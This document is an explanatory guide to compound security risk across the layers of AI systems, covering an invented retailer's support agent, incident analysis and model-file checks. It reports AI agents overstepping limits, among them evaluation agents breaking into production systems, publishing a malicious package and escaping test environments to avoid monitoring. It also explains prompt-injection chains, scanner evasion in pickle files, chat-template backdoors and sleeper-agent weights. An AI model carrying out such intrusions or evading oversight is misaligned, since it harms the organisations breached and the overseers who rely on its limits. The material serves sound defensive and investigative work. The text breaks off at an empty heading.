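# Compound risk across the layers of an AI system: how to find chains, trace incidents and map blast radius

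## The four layers of an AI system and how they connect

Compound risk arises when weaknesses in different parts of a system combine. The parts of an AI system are easy to overlook because the user sees only a text box, not the stack of software behind it, which often comes from several suppliers. A weakness that looks tolerable in one part can become serious if it gives an attacker what they need to attack the next.

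An AI system has four main layers. A *model file* holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the configuration, templates and code that come with them. An *inference server* is software that loads a model file and answers requests to the model. A *retrieval store* is a collection of indexed documents from which a program fetches passages to add to the model's input. An *agent* is a model in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions in other systems.

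Other papers divide the stack differently. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on such systems, separates applications from the software and hardware beneath them. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, 2026) separates infrastructure, tools and protocols, agent behaviour, and the model. A division into file, server, store and agent is practical because each is a concrete thing to which a company can assign an owner.

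### One request through the four layers

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support desk. A kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and she wants her money back.

Before she wrote, an engineer had downloaded a model file and started an inference server, which loaded the weights into the memory of a graphics processor. According to *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), the software for this job runs the model, processes incoming requests, allocates memory and schedules the work. Of the five such frameworks whose use the paper traced in open-source projects, vLLM was the most widely adopted. The hardware is expensive, so a server normally works on many users' requests at once.

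The customer's message first goes to the agent's program, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The program searches the retrieval store for material close to the message and gets back, say, the shop's page on damaged goods and two old tickets about the same kettle. It then combines the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the retrieved passages and the customer's message into one text, which it gives to the model as input. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, and it lets the answer draw on facts that the model's weights do not contain.

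The inference server runs the assembled text through the model and returns more text. The model cannot refund anything by itself. In an agent, however, some of the output follows a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a lookup of the customer's order. The agent's program reads that output, calls the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the server. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent by this loop. On the second pass, the text includes the order record, and the model outputs a call to the refund tool. On the third, it outputs a call that sends the reply.

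So one polite email required a search of the store, three passes through the server and three tool calls in three other systems. Production pipelines are often longer. The one Banerjee and colleagues describe in their survey also refines the query beforehand and checks the draft answer for compliance and accuracy.

Each tool call needs permission. A *credential* is what a person or program presents to prove it may have access, such as a password, a key or a short-lived token. A *service account* is an identity that belongs to software, not to a person, and has its own permissions. When the agent looks up the kettle order, the database checks what the agent's service account may read. Unless the developers also pass along the customer's identity, nothing at that point ties the lookup to her, and the account can fetch a stranger's order as well as hers.

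### What carries a compromise from one layer to the next

An attacker who controls one layer can take control of an adjacent layer only if something crosses between them and the second layer acts on it. The four things that can cross are running code, credentials, data, and text that a model takes as an instruction.

Running code is the most familiar to security teams, though few people expect it in a model file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is there. A configuration file can completely describe a standard model, but a model with a new attention mechanism, for example, also needs the Python code that implements it. If the user turns on the option to trust that code, the loading library runs it with the same privileges as any other local program. Certain file formats have the problem without any such option. Hugging Face's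 documentation page *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a file in the pickle format, long the default for one major machine-learning library, can run arbitrary code. An attacker who compromises the model file can therefore compromise the inference server too. Most custom code may well be innocent. Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories that contain some, and much of it exists because the models would not work without it.

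Credentials come next, since code on a machine can generally use whatever access the machine has. A cloud host can often get temporary keys from a *metadata service*, an internal address that answers programs running on that host. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, lists such services among the things that model-written code might reach from a built-in demonstration tool. It advises operators to isolate the network and give each component only the access it needs. A stolen credential complicates defense because it works even on a layer with no flaw of its own, such as a storage service that does what a valid key allows.

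Altered data can cause harm without any malicious code or theft in the later layers. Suppose an attacker edits a wiki page to change the refund period from 30 days to 300. Every program then works as its developers intended, but the retrieval store indexes the false figure, the agent quotes it, and the shop starts paying refunds it does not owe.

The last carrier is specific to language models. *Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. He doesn't need access to the system and only has to know that it will read what he sends.

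This happens because a model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel. NIST compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed. Programmers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep the user's text in a slot the database never reads as a command. A language model has no such slot and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

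In practice the two positions are close. NIST also finds that current defences do not fully protect against injection, and it suggests that designers assume injection can happen wherever a model reads untrusted material. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy is a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can induce it to use on their behalf. He treats an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools as the worst case to plan for.

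Data and instructions are hard to police separately because the same sentence can be either. A complaint that ends with an odd line is harmless while it sits in a ticket archive that only people read. Once a program copies the archive into a retrieval store and an agent acts on what it finds there, the agent may treat the odd line as a command. Judging how dangerous a document is therefore requires knowing what will read it.

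### The support assistant

The support assistant is an invented system, and all its figures are illustrative. A retailer uses it to answer customers and settle small claims.

| Part | What it is | What it can reach or affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | An open-weight model from a public hub | The inference host, which loads it |
| Inference host | The machine that runs the inference server; it holds a cloud credential | The retrieval store, since the credential can also write there |
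| Retrieval store | An index that a nightly job fills from public support tickets and an internal wiki | The support agent, which reads its passages |
| Support agent | One service account with four tools | A database of 50,000 customer records (query), email (send), the wiki (edit), refunds of up to $200 (issue) |
| Finance agent | A separate agent that reads the same wiki | Invoices |
| HR agent | A separate agent that reads the same wiki | Payroll |

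An *open-weight* model is one whose developer has published the weights for others to download and run. A *hub* is a site that hosts such models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, holds more than 2 million of them in version-controlled folders, and members of the public can upload their own.

Each of these arrangements is understandable. A cloud host needs a credential to fetch its files, and whoever set the permissions gave it more access than it needed. A support agent that can edit the wiki can record a newly discovered kettle fault for the next person who asks. The finance and HR agents read the wiki because company policies are there.

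Four kinds of writer can put text into the retrieval store. Members of the public can do so through tickets and staff through the wiki, both of which the nightly job loads. The support agent also edits the wiki, so something it writes on Monday can come back to it as a source on Tuesday. Finally, any program on the inference host that obtains the cloud credential can write to the store directly, without waiting for the nightly job.

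### Four reviews and the routes between them

Suppose the retailer has a different specialist review each layer. This division makes sense because, as Yang and colleagues argue, weaknesses in different layers need different kinds of evidence. A recognisable version number can show that a server has a known flaw, but a person or model has to read a tool description for meaning to find out that it is poisoned. Testers can find an agent's misuse of its tools by conversing with the running system, and they have to measure a model's resistance to manipulation statistically, over many attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that no scanner that relies on one method can cover the whole stack.

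The first reviewer scans the model file and finds custom loading code, which is common, but no known malicious pattern. The reviewer also expects the file to run on a well-isolated host. The second reviewer finds that host up to date and closed to the internet, and does not worry about its cloud credential because only the company's own software runs there. The third reviewer sees that outsiders cannot write directly to the retrieval store and that its tickets contain nothing executable, so the worst outcome seems to be a poor answer. The fourth reviewer checks the agent's tools against its duties, notes the $200 limit on refunds, and accepts the passages the agent reads because they come from the company's own store.

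All four layers pass their reviews. But each reviewer relied on an assumption about a neighbouring layer that they had not been asked to test, and an attacker can get through if those assumptions fail together. Suppose the scan missed something malicious in the loading code. This is quite possible, because Siddiq and colleagues regard manual review as impractical at the scale of the hubs and automated scanning as insufficient. The code runs on the inference host when the server starts and finds the cloud credential there. The credential lets it write a document into the retrieval store. When a customer's question brings up that document, the model takes a line of it as an instruction, and the agent has access to 50,000 customer records and can send email. This route, which uses each of the four carriers once, is a *chain*, a sequence of steps in which each one supplies something the next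 one needs.

A second chain starts with a stranger who has no access to the system and submits a support ticket. The nightly job copies the ticket into the store. Later the support agent retrieves it, treats part of it as an instruction and edits a wiki page. The finance agent, which was outside the scope of all four reviews, reads that page and can reach the invoices. The ticket has to surface in a search, the attack has to fool both models, and the support agent has to be able to make the edit without a person's approval. Any of these conditions may fail on a given day, and estimating how likely they are takes a tool such as an attack graph, which maps every known route to a harmful outcome.

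Researchers have built attacks of this general kind. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) manipulated a knowledge database so that an agent sent users' data to a malicious application. Because they chose their target, the demonstration shows that such chains can work but not how often they occur. In a survey two years earlier, Banerjee and colleagues found that research often examined the parts of these systems in isolation, and that combining weaknesses across layers let attacks work with fewer assumptions about what the attacker could already do. For instance, an attacker can tamper with the retailer's store without administrator rights if a model file can carry code that finds the right key.

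The fourth reviewer might have asked who can write to the store, and the second reviewer might have asked what else the credential gives access to. Each question connects two of the reviews, and the answers call for different repairs. If the retailer removes the host credential's permission to write to the store, that breaks the first chain but not the second chain, which never used that credential.

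## Why to look for contributing conditions and not one root cause

After an incident, managers usually ask the investigator for the root cause, as if there were only one. When a system's four layers have four different owners, asking for a single cause also encourages each owner to look for it in someone else's layer.

"The cause" of an incident can mean any of three things. The *trigger* is the event that set off the harm when it did. A *necessary condition* is a fact without which the harm would not have happened. A *jointly sufficient set* is a group of conditions that together produce the harm. When a spark from a light switch ignites leaking gas in a kitchen, the spark is the trigger, the leak is a necessary condition, and the spark, the gas and the air are a jointly sufficient set. An investigator who stops at the spark may replace the switch without fixing the leak.

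### Testing a condition

In an invented incident at the retailer, a stranger submits a ticket about a kettle on Monday, and the ticket's last line is an instruction. The nightly job copies the ticket into the retrieval store. On Wednesday a customer asks how to descale her kettle, the search brings up the ticket, and the support agent follows the instruction, querying the customer database and emailing 400 records to an address outside the company.

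A *contributing condition* is a fact about the system without which the incident would not have happened, or would have done less harm. To test whether a fact qualifies, the investigator states the harm, replaces the fact with a specific and realistic alternative, keeps everything else the same, and works out what would have happened.

| Fact | Realistic alternative | What would have followed | Contributing? |
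|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly job copies every public ticket into the store | It copies only tickets that staff have checked | The ticket stays out, if the checker notices the last line | Yes |
| The agent's account can read every customer's record | It can read only the record of the customer it is serving | One record leaks instead of 400 | Yes |
| The email tool can send to any address | It can send only to the customer on the open ticket | The message to the outside address fails | Yes |
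| A customer asked about kettles on Wednesday | She asks about toasters | The leak waits for the next kettle question | No |
| The inference host's credential can write to the store | It can only read | Nothing changes | No |
| The agent can refund up to $200 | It can refund up to $50 | Nothing changes | No |

The customer's question triggered the leak, but whether it was necessary for the harm depends on how the investigator describes that harm. Without her question, there would have been no leak on Wednesday. But if the harm is that customer records left the company, her question wasn't necessary, because any question about kettles would have had the same result. The host's credential is a weakness the retailer should fix, but it didn't contribute to this leak.

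The test can give the wrong answer when two facts have the same effect. If the stranger had sent the ticket twice, removing one copy would not have prevented the leak, so neither copy would pass the test alone. Testing interchangeable facts as a group solves this problem.

It also needs adapting for language models. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, responders to ordinary software incidents can replay a failure to check a patch, but the output of an AI system is probabilistic. One replay is therefore weak evidence, and the retailer's engineers would have to run the recorded input many times, with and without the condition. Say the agent obeys the ticket's last line in 30 of 100 runs when retrieved passages are unlabeled, and in 3 of 100 when the program labels them as untrusted. The missing label then made the leak more likely, though nobody can show that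 the label would have prevented it on Wednesday.

Practitioners already use one set of conditions in place of a root cause. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes researcher Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, as the support agent does, an attacker can steal data through it with a single injected prompt. The three conditions are enough to make the theft possible, but the attacker still has to write a prompt that works. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns the set into a limit, allowing an agent no more than two of the properties without human approval.

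The same article names an architectural root cause for prompt injection, which is that language models receive instructions and data through a single channel. This cause passes the counterfactual test. But every agent built on a language model has the same shared channel, so it cannot explain why this retailer lost 400 records and a competitor lost none. The retailer also cannot change it.

### Three theories of accidents

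Safety researchers came to distrust single-cause explanations after a run of industrial disasters in the 1970s and 1980s. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how the psychologist James Reason, one of these researchers, developed his theory of accidents. In 1988 he compared an organisation's hidden weaknesses to germs already present in a body. On this view, an accident takes a combination of factors, each necessary but none sufficient to get through the defences. The nuclear engineer John Wreathall contributed the idea that these defences come in successive layers.

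*Human error* (Reason, 2000) pictures the layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason attributes the holes to *active failures*, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system, and *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses already in the system. He first called the latter latent errors, but Wreathall pointed out that a decision can create such a weakness without being a mistake. Letting the support agent edit the wiki was a decision of that kind.

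An investigator following Reason's theory examines each defence that the harm got past and asks what had weakened it and whose decision that was. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues summarise the places to look as four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influences.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about defences. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he identified two properties of dangerous systems. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows the last with so little slack that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that grows out of small, unremarkable failures. He called such accidents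 "normal" because they are to be expected, not because they are frequent.

An investigator following his approach looks for unplanned interactions and missing slack, and the support assistant has both. The agent can read its own wiki edits back as a source, which is an unplanned interaction. Slack is missing because the agent can query the database and send the email before anyone has seen either step.

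Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity of their own. Help Net Security reports a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool, that fits that warning. Cursor kept a list of commands it would run without asking the user. An attacker who had tampered with the environment could use those commands to run malicious code without the user's approval.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a matter of control. A system has constraints that must hold, such as "a customer's data goes only to that customer", and people and software enforce them by giving commands and watching the results. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, for instance because nobody was responsible for a constraint, or because a controller acted on an outdated picture of the process. An accident can therefore happen without any component breaking. In the kettle incident, the nightly job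 copied what it was built to copy, the database answered a valid query and the email tool sent a message. An investigator using this approach would write down the constraint that was violated, ask who or what was supposed to enforce it, and find that nothing was enforcing it.

The three disagree about what can be done to prevent accidents. Reason thought an organisation could find latent conditions before an accident, and that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. Perrow thought some systems would stay dangerous however many defences people added, and that society should give up a few of them. Leveson expects better design to succeed, but she objects to describing accidents as chains of events. Such descriptions leave out feedback and slow drift, and make it easy for investigators to pick one link as the root cause.

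Critics have similarly called Reason's model simplistic and too general, but Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a systemic model that high-risk industries still use. A chain is still a good description of an attacker's route through an AI system, because the attacker needs the credential before the write access. It is a poor explanation of why four competent reviewers saw nothing wrong. Leveson's question about who enforced the constraint is more useful for explaining that.

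### Factors in an agent's incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI agents. It draws on methods from fields such as aviation, which follow a "chain of causes" from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. It sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds.

*System factors* come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the *scaffolding* (the agent's program). *Contextual factors* are specific to a deployment or task. Examples include a vague request, more tool access than the task needs, or a web page with a hidden instruction.

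*Cognitive errors* are observable faults in what the agent did. The agent may have missed an input, misinterpreted it, chosen a poor action, or carried out an action wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so "the model got confused" is never a complete finding. In the kettle incident, the model made an error of understanding when it treated the end of a complaint as a command. The scaffolding, a system factor, contributed by passing retrieved text to the model unscreened. The contextual factors were the ticket itself, the wide database access and the unrestricted email tool. When a factor could go under two headings, Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one more useful for finding a fix.

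Because the framework centres on the agent, some weaknesses in lower layers, such as custom code in a model file or a credential on an inference host, do not fit neatly under training, prompts or scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues say their categories are not exhaustive. A team that uses them across a whole stack should also record the layer of each factor.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues can tell from public information that Copilot had access to the inbox and that the scaffolding neither filtered the input nor caught the harmful output, but they can't tell which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to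 distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. These faults would need different repairs, and investigators would need activity logs and a record of the model's reasoning to tell which one occurred.

Microsoft tells responders that harmful behaviour can emerge from the interaction of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved text and the user's context. Even with full access, investigators may therefore narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. The response should go ahead without waiting for certainty.

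Ezell and colleagues describe a case from April 2025 in which an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had every record of its own system, but could only suggest that several training changes, which each seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem.

Microsoft does not say how many of its investigations end without tracing the incident to one defect. It also sells AI systems, and a supplier benefits if customers stop expecting anyone to find the defect. Investigators who conclude that there was no single defect should therefore list the factors they narrowed the search to and the tests they used to do so.

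### How common chains are

Almost every event has several contributing conditions. Even a theft through an unlocked door requires a thief and something worth stealing. This doesn't show that incidents tend to come from chains, which are sequences in which each step supplies something for the next. To support that claim, someone would have to count how many incidents in a representative group of AI incidents were chains.

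The roundups of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community that catalogues security risks in AI applications, do not provide that count. The project says its report on the third quarter of 2026 consolidates "selected" major incidents and disclosures. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with the project, highlights three of the cases. In one, OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by combining exposed credentials with software flaws. In another, two waves of self-spreading malware got into software packages, more than 170 in the first wave, and exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants.

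In the third case, an evaluation agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, and it published a malicious package to a public registry. The next link in the chain was again a safety device, a security scanner that installed the package and exposed credentials. The agent then used those credentials to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

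All three incidents are chains, but an editor chose to highlight them from a list that was already selective. They show how bad chains can be, but they can't be used to estimate what share of incidents are chains.

OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote of practitioners made up 75% of the 2026 ranking, and data from 6,639 incidents in public databases made up the rest. However, the list ranks types of risk, so readers can't tell from it how many steps an incident took.

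The collection also has gaps. Prompt injection ranked first, although the databases hold few cases of it. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks are recorded. That is plausible, but the databases would also hold few cases if successful injections were rare, or if victims without good logs did not recognise them.

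Published post-mortems have a stronger bias. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These include escapes from test environments and attempts to avoid monitoring, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the tests. Only a few will ever get a public account, and those are likely to be severe or to have spread to another organisation and become hard to keep quiet. A team that finds a leaked key and revokes it the same afternoon usually has nothing to publish.

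James Reason noted that investigators find more latent conditions the deeper they look. If two teams studied the same event, one for a day and the other for three months, the second would report the longer chain.

Incident databases can err in the opposite direction, with labels that make an incident look as if it had one cause, whatever a proper investigation would have found. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news articles, which seldom include logs or system details. One entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias".

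The number of runs behind an incident count is rarely known. Anthropic gave that number in the summer of 2026, in a statement that The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) quotes. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it found three incidents, about one in 47,000 runs. In each, a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's production systems, so each incident took at least two steps. But three cases from one company's security tests cannot represent AI incidents in general.

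Some incidents need only one step. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a Glow Labs finding that some coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots. Developers had asked the agents to prove that an interface fix worked, and the agents posted the screenshots as proof in public code repositories. No attacker took part and no second layer failed. The counterfactual test would still identify more than one contributing condition, including an agent's ability to publish without approval.

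A stolen login can also be enough. Ankura (2026) summarises a study in which the security company SOCRadar searched the output of *infostealers*, malware that copies passwords and session data. SOCRadar found 5,434 records connected with AI services for 482 large enterprises. These records are exposures, not confirmed break-ins, but a thief with a copied session cookie (the token that keeps a user logged in) may be able to skip multi-factor authentication and read the account's prompt history.

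Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers got in using compromised credentials in 67% of the ransomware intrusions the company investigated in the second quarter. That figure covers only how they got in, and they still had to reach something worth encrypting. It isn't specific to AI systems, but a cloud credential on an inference host can be stolen in the same way.

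Some of the most serious cases published in 2026 involved chains, but it is unknown whether most AI incidents do. A defender who assumes that they do may spend a month on attack graphs while a working key remains exposed in a public repository.

### Objections, and when to stop

If there is a single fixable flaw, the team should fix it, and sometimes that is nearly all the work needed. When an endpoint was open to the internet without a password and the data lay directly behind it, a long inquiry will add little. In the kettle incident, however, screening tickets would not be enough, because a wiki page could still carry an instruction to the same agent, with the same access to 50,000 records. The leaders of OWASP's list suggest building systems so that when someone fools the model, "nothing important breaks". To do that, a team has to know which other conditions turned a fooled model into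 a loss.

People can still be held responsible when an incident has many contributing conditions. Those conditions are facts about the system, so listing them does not excuse the person who sent the ticket. Reason contrasted a "person approach", which concentrates on the errors of people on the front line, with a "system approach", but he did not conclude that individuals are never answerable. Flight Safety Australia describes his later idea of a *just culture*, in which people and their organisation share responsibility for safety. An investigator can put this into practice by giving every condition a repair date and a named owner, who may be a supplier.

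A valid objection to listing contributing conditions is that the list has no natural end. The kettle incident, for example, also depended on the retailer selling kettles. An investigator therefore needs one rule for which conditions to include and another for how far to trace each one.

The list has enough conditions when they are jointly sufficient, so that a colleague who has only the list can retell the incident from the ticket to the 400 records without a gap. The investigator removes any condition that fails the counterfactual test. If the remaining gap is the model's own behaviour, the investigator notes how often the agent obeyed the line in the reruns and stops there.

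The investigator asks why each condition existed, and keeps asking as long as the answer points to a change that someone can make and that would prevent more problems than the repairs already listed would. Suppose the email tool could send anywhere because a developer had copied it from an internal project, and the agent could read every record because it had inherited an account meant for sales reports. Both went live because nobody at the retailer reviews an agent's permissions before launch. That answer is useful because one new review would catch both mistakes and also cover the finance and HR agents.

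The investigator stops at the missing review. It may be missing because the security team has only four people, and the investigator can report that to management. But a staff shortage would explain almost any incident at the company and doesn't help anyone choose a repair for this one.

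## Checking what a compromised model file or inference server makes possible

The reviewers of the retailer's model file and inference host each relied on an untested assumption about the other's layer. A reviewer can test such an assumption by supposing that an attacker already controls the other layer, then working out what the attacker could do from there and which check would have revealed the problem.

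An attacker can compromise a model file by adding code that runs when the server loads it, by altering the template or configuration that comes with the weights, or by training the weights to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input.

### Code that runs when the file loads

A program that loads a pickle file runs the file's instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. As Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) explain in *ShadowPickle*, these instructions can import a function from a Python library and call it. A legitimate model file needs them to rebuild its arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to run system commands. On the retailer's host, those commands could read the cloud credential.

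Malicious files seem to be rare on public hubs. Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier scans of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (one in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (one in 900). The scans used different detectors, and each counted only what its detector could recognise, so the true rate could be higher than either.

Model files are usually checked with a scanner. Pradhan and colleagues tested five open-source scanners on 3,000 model files in which they had hidden malicious code, using three new methods designed to evade detection, and on 3,000 popular models they assumed were harmless.

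| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | Looks for anything outside an approved list | 0 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Refuses to load anything outside an approved list | 961 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 319 | 0 |

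The tools missed 7,280 of 15,000 tests, or 49%, but their results varied widely. Two missed everything, and Fickling caught everything only by flagging nearly every harmless model as well. The researchers built the files to get past scanners, so the results show how a skilled attacker would fare, not how much ordinary malware gets through. PickleScan caught all five samples of an older attack.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If one download in 1,000 is malicious, the restricted loader's error rates in this test would produce about 26 false alarms for each correct one, and staff may get used to overriding the loader. In another test that Pradhan and colleagues cite, the loader rejected 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models because they used functions outside its list of allowed functions. Some well-known model providers tell users to switch it off.

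All 961 of the restricted loader's misses came from one method, which requires the victim to install an extra software package first. The package replaces an approved function with the attacker's version under the same name, and the loader checks only the name. None of the five scanners that Hugging Face runs flagged this method either. A reviewer who scans the model file should therefore also check any packages listed in its setup instructions.

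A weights-only format such as safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain only a description of the arrays and the numbers themselves, with no instructions for the loader to carry out. PyTorch's restricted loader has a "weights only" setting, but it still reads pickle files. Safetensors doesn't help if the user also allows custom Python code stored in the same folder as the weights. It also doesn't prevent the other two compromises, because the server applies a template by design and a backdoor is part of the numbers.

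An attacker can exploit a bug in a model loader with a file that contains no code. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), a malformed model file could make the server read past the end of the allocated memory. An attacker could exploit the flaw remotely without logging in.

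### An altered template

A chat model takes its input in a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the developer and which from the user. The *chat template* is a small program that produces this layout for every request. GGUF, a common format for *quantized* models (models stored at lower precision to save memory), puts the template in the same file as the weights.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the chat template, not the model's weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's latest message, the altered template inserted an extra instruction before the operator's system prompt. They tested 18 models on factual questions, using "please answer precisely" as the phrase. The altered template and the phrase together cut average accuracy from 90% to 15%, while either one alone changed it by about two percentage points.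 The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a user would have had little reason to doubt them.

The method also worked on agents. In a demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the checkout form, and in none of the three that did not. This is a small sample, but the researchers also ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two of the models and in 19% with a third. A defence that marks retrieved text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction was never in that text.

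At the retailer, an attacker could choose "refund" as the trigger. Customers would supply the trigger, so the attacker would not need a ticket, access to the retrieval store or the host's credential.

Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a reviewer can extract it and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. The researchers' addition took fewer than ten lines. Many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so a person has to judge any differences. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical across a whole hub, but a retailer with one model has only one template to read. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. A scanner that looked for suspicious patterns could have flagged them, although an attacker who expected such a scanner could disguise the trigger.

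### Backdoored weights

An attacker can also put the trigger into the weights by poisoning the training data, fine-tuning the model or editing its parameters directly. The attacker gains about the same as from an altered template, but this backdoor survives when the retailer replaces the template, and there is no text to inspect. It takes more work, because the attacker has to train or modify a model. Further training by the user may not remove it. Fogel and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

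The check for this is a behavioural test, which can miss a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of customer messages, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, a tester who replays 1,000 old messages has a 90% chance of never using it, and would need to replay about 30,000 for a 95% chance of using it at least once. The tester must also notice that the answer is wrong. An attacker who plans to write in as a customer can choose a string that no real customer would type, so replaying old messages will not reveal it.

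The counts of malicious models on hubs say little about this threat, because the detectors behind them look for code.

### What a hash or signature can prove

A *hash* is a short value calculated from every byte of a file, so any change to the file changes the hash. If the retailer's copy has the hash the developer published, nobody altered the code, template or weights on the way. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the published hash. A *digital signature* addresses this because the developer signs the hash with a private key the attacker does not have. Both checks show where a file came from, but not whether the developer was honest or kept the key safe.

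Often the developer has published no hash to check a model file against, because developers usually publish their models at full precision and volunteers make most of the smaller GGUF versions that people run. Converting a file changes its hash, and Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of who built them. The retailer can avoid relying on volunteers' conversions by downloading the developer's weights, converting them in-house and recording the hash of the result.

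### Servers that anyone can use

The simplest weakness in an inference server is a missing login. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, but it doesn't ask for a password. If an operator opens it to the internet, strangers can use its models and download, copy or create models on the server. If a stranger can give an altered model the name that the agent requests, they can compromise the model file without access to a model hub.

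Strangers have left models on open Ollama servers. The security company Rapid7 scanned for these servers on 10 November 2026 and read the list of models on each. It found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 servers, or 55%, including models with telltale names on 3,091 servers and models loaded from a bare internet address on 1,817. The method misses anyone who only used the existing models, so the share with uninvited users may be higher. A strange name in the list shows that someone wrote to the server, but not that they did any harm.

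Estimates of the number of exposed servers differ too much to show a trend. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026 through Shodan, an index of devices connected to the internet. The same query had returned only 1,139 in September 2025, but insecurestack attributes part of the rise to better indexing. Cyera's estimate in May 2026 was about 300,000. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes an internet scan conducted with the company Censys. The scan found 175,000 servers, 48% of which supported tool calls, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

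Broader counts include other kinds of software. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 internet addresses with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The count covers 44 products, and 113,926 of the hosts run n8n, a workflow tool. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP login. That scan might have missed logins built into the applications, and Mysterium VPN may have a commercial interest in the result because it sells privacy software.

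The retailer can find out in a few minutes whether its own server is open by trying to connect to it from outside. It can't learn this from any of these totals.

### What Symantec's decoy recorded

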